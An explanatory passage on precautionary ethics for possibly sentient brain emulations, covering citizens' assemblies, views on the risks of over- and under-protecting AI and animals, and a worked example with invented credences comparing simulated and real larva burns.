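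Birch wants citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen members of the public who hear evidence and make recommendations, to judge which precautions are proportionate. He discussed these assemblies and simulated worm and fly brains in an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours. An assembly can decide how much a small risk of suffering matters, but it would also need a rough estimate of that risk, and experts' estimates for a simulated larva would range from zero to quite high.

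Browning and Veit also favour precaution, because they think ethical decisions can't wait until someone works out how to measure consciousness. Long and colleagues accept precaution for animals, since failing to protect an animal that suffers is usually much worse than protecting one that doesn't. But for AI, they think mistakes in either direction could do serious harm.

The other mistake could harm living animals. If rules made emulations expensive, some researchers would go back to burning living larvae. Under the invented credences, a living larva has a 0.2 chance of feeling pain and an emulated one 0.048, so replacing a real burn with a single simulated one reduces the expected number of painful burns by about three-quarters. But simulated burns are easy to run, and running five for each real burn replaced would raise the expected number above its original level.
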